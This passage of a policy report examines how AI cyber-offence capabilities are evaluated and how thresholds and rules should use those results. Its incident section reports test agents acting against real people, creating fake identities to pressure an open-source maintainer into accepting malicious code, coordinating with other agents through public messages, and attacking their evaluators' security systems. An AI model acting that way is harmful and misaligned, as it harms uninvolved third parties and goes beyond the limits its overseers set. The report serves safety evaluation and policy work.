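A more immediate danger of imitating attackers is that agents may act against real targets during the test. This happened to AISI in July 2026, while it was testing seven models on two cyber ranges with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

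In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a capable attacker would. It had not told them to stay away from real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains what happened, since agents in other runs behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

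The incident also exposed a problem with counting successes. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Evaluators who calculate pass@k or a confidence interval usually treat runs as independent. If agents have open internet access, a later run may succeed because of something an earlier run left online, and the evaluator may not notice.

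AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. It was then able to resume most of the work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Agents no longer get internet access by default, and staff must justify each decision to allow it.

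In a similar incident at OpenAI, agents working on ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating its leading models.

Better-behaved models might make such restrictions less necessary, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

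### Reading results from tests without the open internet

Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, argues that evaluators can measure a model's capabilities only under conditions as close as possible to the real threat, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). He and others suggest controlled internet access for some models. The Next Web (2026) points out that Irregular has an interest in this debate, because its own configuration errors had let models reach the internet during tests. Lahav's argument is still sound. Attackers have internet access, and an agent tested without it can't look up documentation, download a missing tool or try to deceive a company's employees, unless the evaluator supplies a substitute.

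It is unclear how much testing without internet access lowers scores. The effect is probably small on self-contained puzzles. When OpenAI let gpt-oss browse during its cyber tests, the agent rarely found anything useful, although newer models may search better. The effect could be larger on long attacks that need outside tools or contact with people. Internet access can also inflate scores, because agents sometimes find published solutions. The lower score from an offline test may therefore measure skill more accurately, even if it is a worse guide to what an attacker could do.

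Evaluators should state what internet access they allowed, along with the token budget. This matters particularly when comparing tests from before and after the summer of 2026. A new model that scores no higher than its predecessor may still be more capable, because the predecessor may have had access to the open internet during its test.

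## How could results over a range of modifications set thresholds?

A rule could use a range of results to set a threshold if it specified the attacker, budget and success rate it was meant to cover. Few rules do this. Most company policies require thorough testing but let developers decide how thorough is enough. OpenAI had to make that decision about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, and it relied partly on tests that gave the model far more time and help than an ordinary benchmark does.

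### The same agent on both sides of a line

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protections. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, says that every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be hard.

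An agent's score depends on its configuration, which is part of what makes thresholds hard to set. In an example from AISI, success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, and AISI warns that this rise could take a model across a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%. If success rises with the logarithm of the token budget, the agent reaches about 17.5% at 10 million tokens and crosses the threshold at about 14 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore clear a model that exceeds the threshold at 50 million.

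AISI wants policymakers to have estimates of the most a model can do, rather than scores at one fixed budget. Those estimates are hard to produce while scores are still rising at the largest budgets anyone has tested. A rule can avoid this problem by including the budget in the threshold, for example 20% success at up to $50 per attempt. Evaluators can check that directly, but whoever writes the rule then has to justify the $50 limit.

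### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
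| Critical | With tools, find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them |

Neither definition includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a budget. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, but a model that crosses one does not automatically count as High or Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

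The framework is more specific about elicitation. OpenAI says its tests should approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. Evaluators should use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, and should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. This is close to the reasoning behind a risk envelope, but OpenAI asks only for the top of the range.

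### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI began taking precautions before its models had clearly reached either level. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

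OpenAI took the same approach to the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

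On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level. The company said that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI's finding describes what Astra could do with tools and few restrictions, not what an ordinary customer gets. OpenAI then judged separately whether its safeguards would keep that ability from attackers, so a model can be rated Critical and still go on sale.

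### What OpenAI's experts tested

The most direct evidence came from long tests on real, widely used software. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in targets that included a hardened browser and the core of an operating system. It ran in OpenAI's standard coding scaffold at a very high reasoning setting, with web access, the targets' source code and up to 64 sub-agents. Experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas.

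Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's security features, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights on the operating system to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

These tests show that Astra could do such work at least once, but not how reliably, because OpenAI gives neither the number of runs nor their cost. If all 64 sub-agents had worked throughout the first 29 hours, they would have used 1,856 agent-hours, far more than a typical benchmark allows.

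OpenAI also used 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it runs internally, such as programs that read files or control network traffic. Astra broke into 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown, so memory of published attacks explains little of the result.

### Why Irregular found no successful attack on hardened targets

Irregular's outside assessment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Irregular says that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, although it exploited serious flaws in real products. Astra was also only about as good as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at avoiding detection, with average success rates of 52% and 51% respectively on those tasks.

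The two findings can both be true because the tests differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, but Irregular's test environment had no public internet access. OpenAI describes runs of up to 29 hours with many sub-agents, and Irregular does not publish comparable limits. Astra exploited a browser in Irregular's tests after Irregular had switched off the protection that confines web content. In OpenAI's test, Astra escaped that kind of protection on the official release.

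OpenAI's threshold is defined by what a model "can" do, so a success in one realistic configuration counts for more than failures in weaker ones, if an attacker could obtain the same configuration. The threshold also requires success on "many" hardened critical systems, but the published evidence for that is thinner. OpenAI describes two hardened targets in detail. Its experts may have seen more, and Astra's results on less protected products make further successes likely, but an outside reader cannot confirm the number.

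There was also little public evidence for the other half of the Critical definition, complete attacks on hardened targets. AISI's "Zero Energy" results provided some evidence three months later, when Astra took over a hardened network in every completed run, although nobody was defending it. OpenAI's early designation looks reasonable in hindsight, because a company that waited until it was certain about every part of the definition would have released the model first.

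### A perfect score that settled little

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was less useful for the decision than it sounds. The agent had five attempts at each of the 41 flaws. OpenAI gave full credit if the agent managed to run code of its choice in any attempt, and partial credit for any intermediate step it completed in at least one of the five.

An agent can therefore get a perfect score even if some of its attempts fail. If an agent had a 60% chance of full success on each attempt at each flaw, it would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a given flaw, and about a 66% chance of doing so on all 41 flaws.

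Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, so the benchmark could not show what more compute added. Some of the score also came from memory. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw.

On OpenAI's newer set of flaws, Astra's score fell to 39.0%, according to noze. The system card confirms that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these flaws, but describes the result as a rate of full code execution. If the 39.0% gives no credit for partial progress or counts single attempts, it is a stricter measure than the earlier 100%, and some of the drop comes from the scoring. Astra would have exceeded a 50% threshold on one version of "ExploitBench" but not the other.

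### How a modified model entered a release decision

OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025 is the clearest case of a developer using results from a modified model. The maliciously fine-tuned version scored below o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High capability threshold. Wallace and colleagues could therefore argue that even a well-funded attacker would probably not bring gpt-oss up to that threshold.

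The argument depends on the tests being better suited to ruling out High capability than to confirming it. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model that does well on puzzles and simple networks may still fall short of High, but one that does badly probably lacks skills it would need for real attacks.

The gpt-oss study also gives extra weight to marginal risk, because a developer can do little once the weights are public. An open-weight release therefore needs a larger safety margin than a model behind an interface. The study compares the trained model with o3, but doesn't state how far below the High threshold the trained model needed to be.

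### What other company policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature that company policies share. The policies differ in how precisely they define it, and some have become less precise over time.

Until October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required evaluators to use 1% of a model's compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger level. Anthropic replaced these numerical rules with general requirements to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The company explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet justify a precise buffer.

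Anthropic's experience with the old rules partly supports that explanation. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But in the Princeton study, extra attempts accounted for nearly all of the 40% gain, so leaving them out could matter a lot for a model near a threshold.

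The July 2026 version of the policy has no cyber threshold. Its table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The policy requires a public Risk Report every three to six months and says that Anthropic will put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but it sets no rule for how to elicit capabilities. Anthropic instead describes a tiered system for evaluating cyber offence in a separate compliance framework.

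The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use alert thresholds that are lower than the danger level, so that an alert comes before a model is likely to cross that level. Evaluators try to give the model the kind of scaffolding that outsiders would build. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or lower the alert threshold. Alert thresholds provide a safety margin, but the framework does not specify how large it should be.

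### What governments ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed text on elicitation. An appendix to its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to avoid under-elicitation and deception by the model. It lists compute, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as things they can adjust. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing and the way people are expected to use the model.

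The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model's capabilities after the test and for possible under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A risk envelope could supply part of that figure, because it shows how far the score moved when evaluators tried harder.

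In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released voluntary draft guidance on misuse that addresses similar issues. It advises developers to consider how attackers could enhance a model, and to leave a wider margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

Rules also have to specify who is responsible for a modified model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to keep its model and the model's derivatives from causing critical harm. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuning took more than that and cost over $10 million, the company that did it would have become the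 responsible developer.

That limit would have covered every training experiment described so far. The Princeton study's 8 GPU-hours amount to at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a millionth of the limit. At the same rental price, a million dollars would buy about 8 × 10²³ operations, even with the chips always running at full speed. SB 1047 would therefore have given developers of covered models a strong reason to test what cheap modifications could do. Developers of open-weight models would also have been answerable for changes they could neither see nor prevent.

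The law that followed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and puts much less weight on derivatives. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model, including versions they have substantially modified. Compute from a developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold that brings a model within the law's scope. The law doesn't hold developers responsible for other people's modifications. It also sets no standard for elicitation, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak test.

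The EU also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The cheap modifications in this report would all use far less. If tests of the original model don't cover these modifications, the modified version may get no official test.

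### Which attacker, and how much money?

A rule that specifies only "a capable attacker" leaves the evaluator to choose the attacker's budget. In its assessment of Astra, OpenAI considered both well-resourced groups and smaller operations, but a single threshold can't suit both well. Almost any strong model may cross a threshold set for an intelligence service, while one set for an amateur with $36 may miss a model that a criminal group could use effectively for $5,000.

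With results over a range of budgets, a rule could set more than one threshold. For example, it might require identity checks if an agent can take over poorly protected networks on a budget of less than $100, and restrict access much more tightly if it can break into hardened software at any budget tested. Evaluators could then raise the budget for the second test without accidentally making the first stricter.

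### One success or many?

For some attacks, a single success is enough. Once an agent has developed a working exploit for a popular browser, the attacker can save it and use it on thousands of machines. The threshold for such attacks should depend on whether the agent succeeds at least once within the budget.

A failed attempt to break into a particular company may warn the target, so a rule about such attacks should use the success rate of a single attempt, preferably against active defenders. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The same agent could therefore be above a 20% threshold for developing exploits, where attackers can retry, and below it for intrusions.

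An evaluator should also try to repeat any success, since a single one can be a fluke or the result of cheating. OpenAI's experts did something similar when they asked for an attack on the official release of the browser.

### With or without safeguards?

Capability thresholds make most sense when applied to results with safeguards off, because safeguards can fail and a thief who steals the weights can remove them. Results with safeguards on matter later, when deciding whether to release the model. Combining the two in one score would make a dangerous model look safer because of filters that might not last.

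Tests of the safeguards need a range of attempts too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had a 91.5% chance of being refused, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, classifiers and account bans make repeated attempts harder, but they also need testing against a persistent attacker.

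### How much margin, and when to test again?

A test result starts to go out of date as soon as the evaluator publishes it. Scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper, so the same model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Developers also train new versions between tests.

A developer can roughly estimate how much margin it needs for new models from the time between tests. Suppose a rule requires stronger protections at a time horizon of 8 hours, and horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. Horizons would grow about 2.4-fold in six months, so a developer who tests twice a year would need to act when a model reaches about 3.3 hours. One who tests every three months could wait until about 5.1 hours.

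This calculation assumes steady progress, which developers can't count on. On OpenAI's set of 22 challenges, the number solved rose from one to ten in one generation of models. If an important step suddenly becomes possible, a margin based on the past trend will be too small. Evaluators might do better to test partly trained models during development, as OpenAI's framework allows.

Reassessing only on a fixed schedule also misses changes to existing models. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if a change in how the company offers a model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or releasing its weights, makes the old assessment unreliable. OpenAI also says it will watch for better elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. But when it fine-tunes a model that it has already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there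 is reason to think its abilities have risen significantly. This rule is sensible for small product updates but would be risky for fine-tuning on security tasks, since the academic studies found that such training produced large gains for some models.

The developer should also retest its models, including older open-weight ones, when a public scaffold greatly raises scores. It can then at least warn defenders that those older models have become more useful to attackers.

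### Acting too early or too late

A threshold that triggers too early does harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If defenders lose access to a model while attackers use a comparable one, the restriction may make successful attacks more likely.

Acting too late can do more harm than acting too early, and the mistake may be permanent. Suppose that restricting a safe model causes a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one without enough protection causes a loss of 10. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 10p from releasing it and 1 − p from restricting it. Restricting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a mistaken open-weight release caused a loss of 50 units because nobody could reverse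 it, this threshold would fall to about 2%.

Nobody knows the real costs well enough to use such numbers directly. Still, the reasoning supports acting before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing stronger protections because it expected its next models to be increasingly likely to need them.

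The calculation also shows why a single low threshold shouldn't apply to every precaution. Closer monitoring and tighter security are far less disruptive than cancelling a release, so they can begin at a lower probability. OpenAI followed roughly this order with Astra, tightening its internal controls in August and deciding on release in September.

Competition can weaken a threshold even when the test is good. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not implement adequate protections before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February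 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

### Does extra inference undermine limits on training compute?

Many rules use training compute to decide which models need attention, because developers can estimate it before training a model. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer is also large enough. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

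The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference compute could make limits on training compute less useful, since a developer or attacker could train a smaller model and let it work for longer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this with public benchmark results, starting from a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

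Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score, but in the example behind this figure, the models trained with less compute needed 14 times as many tokens. To score 70% on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

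An attacker might be able to afford either model for a single valuable target. If an attempt with the larger model costs $10, an attempt with the smaller one would cost $140 to $250 at the same price per token, and probably less in practice because smaller models are usually cheaper to run. But if each tenfold difference in training compute takes 25 times as many tokens to make up, a thousandfold difference would take about 16,000 times as many, and Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off well before that. Models with more training compute also did better at every inference budget. He concludes that limits on training compute remain workable but should account for what extra inference can add.

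That conclusion is less certain for hacking. The study used no cyber benchmarks, and AISI's cyber scores were still rising at budgets far larger than 1.6 million tokens. But Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tended to gain more from extra tokens on harder tasks, which suggests that small models would have trouble with long attacks no matter how many tokens they used.

Training compute also doesn't measure the effect of prompts, scaffolds or repeated attempts, none of which require training. A regulator can use it to decide which models to test, but not to determine which attackers could use them or at what price. When Fan and colleagues let agents revise their own scaffolds, success rates rose well above those achieved with retries, but a limit on training compute would not have distinguished the revised agents from the originals.
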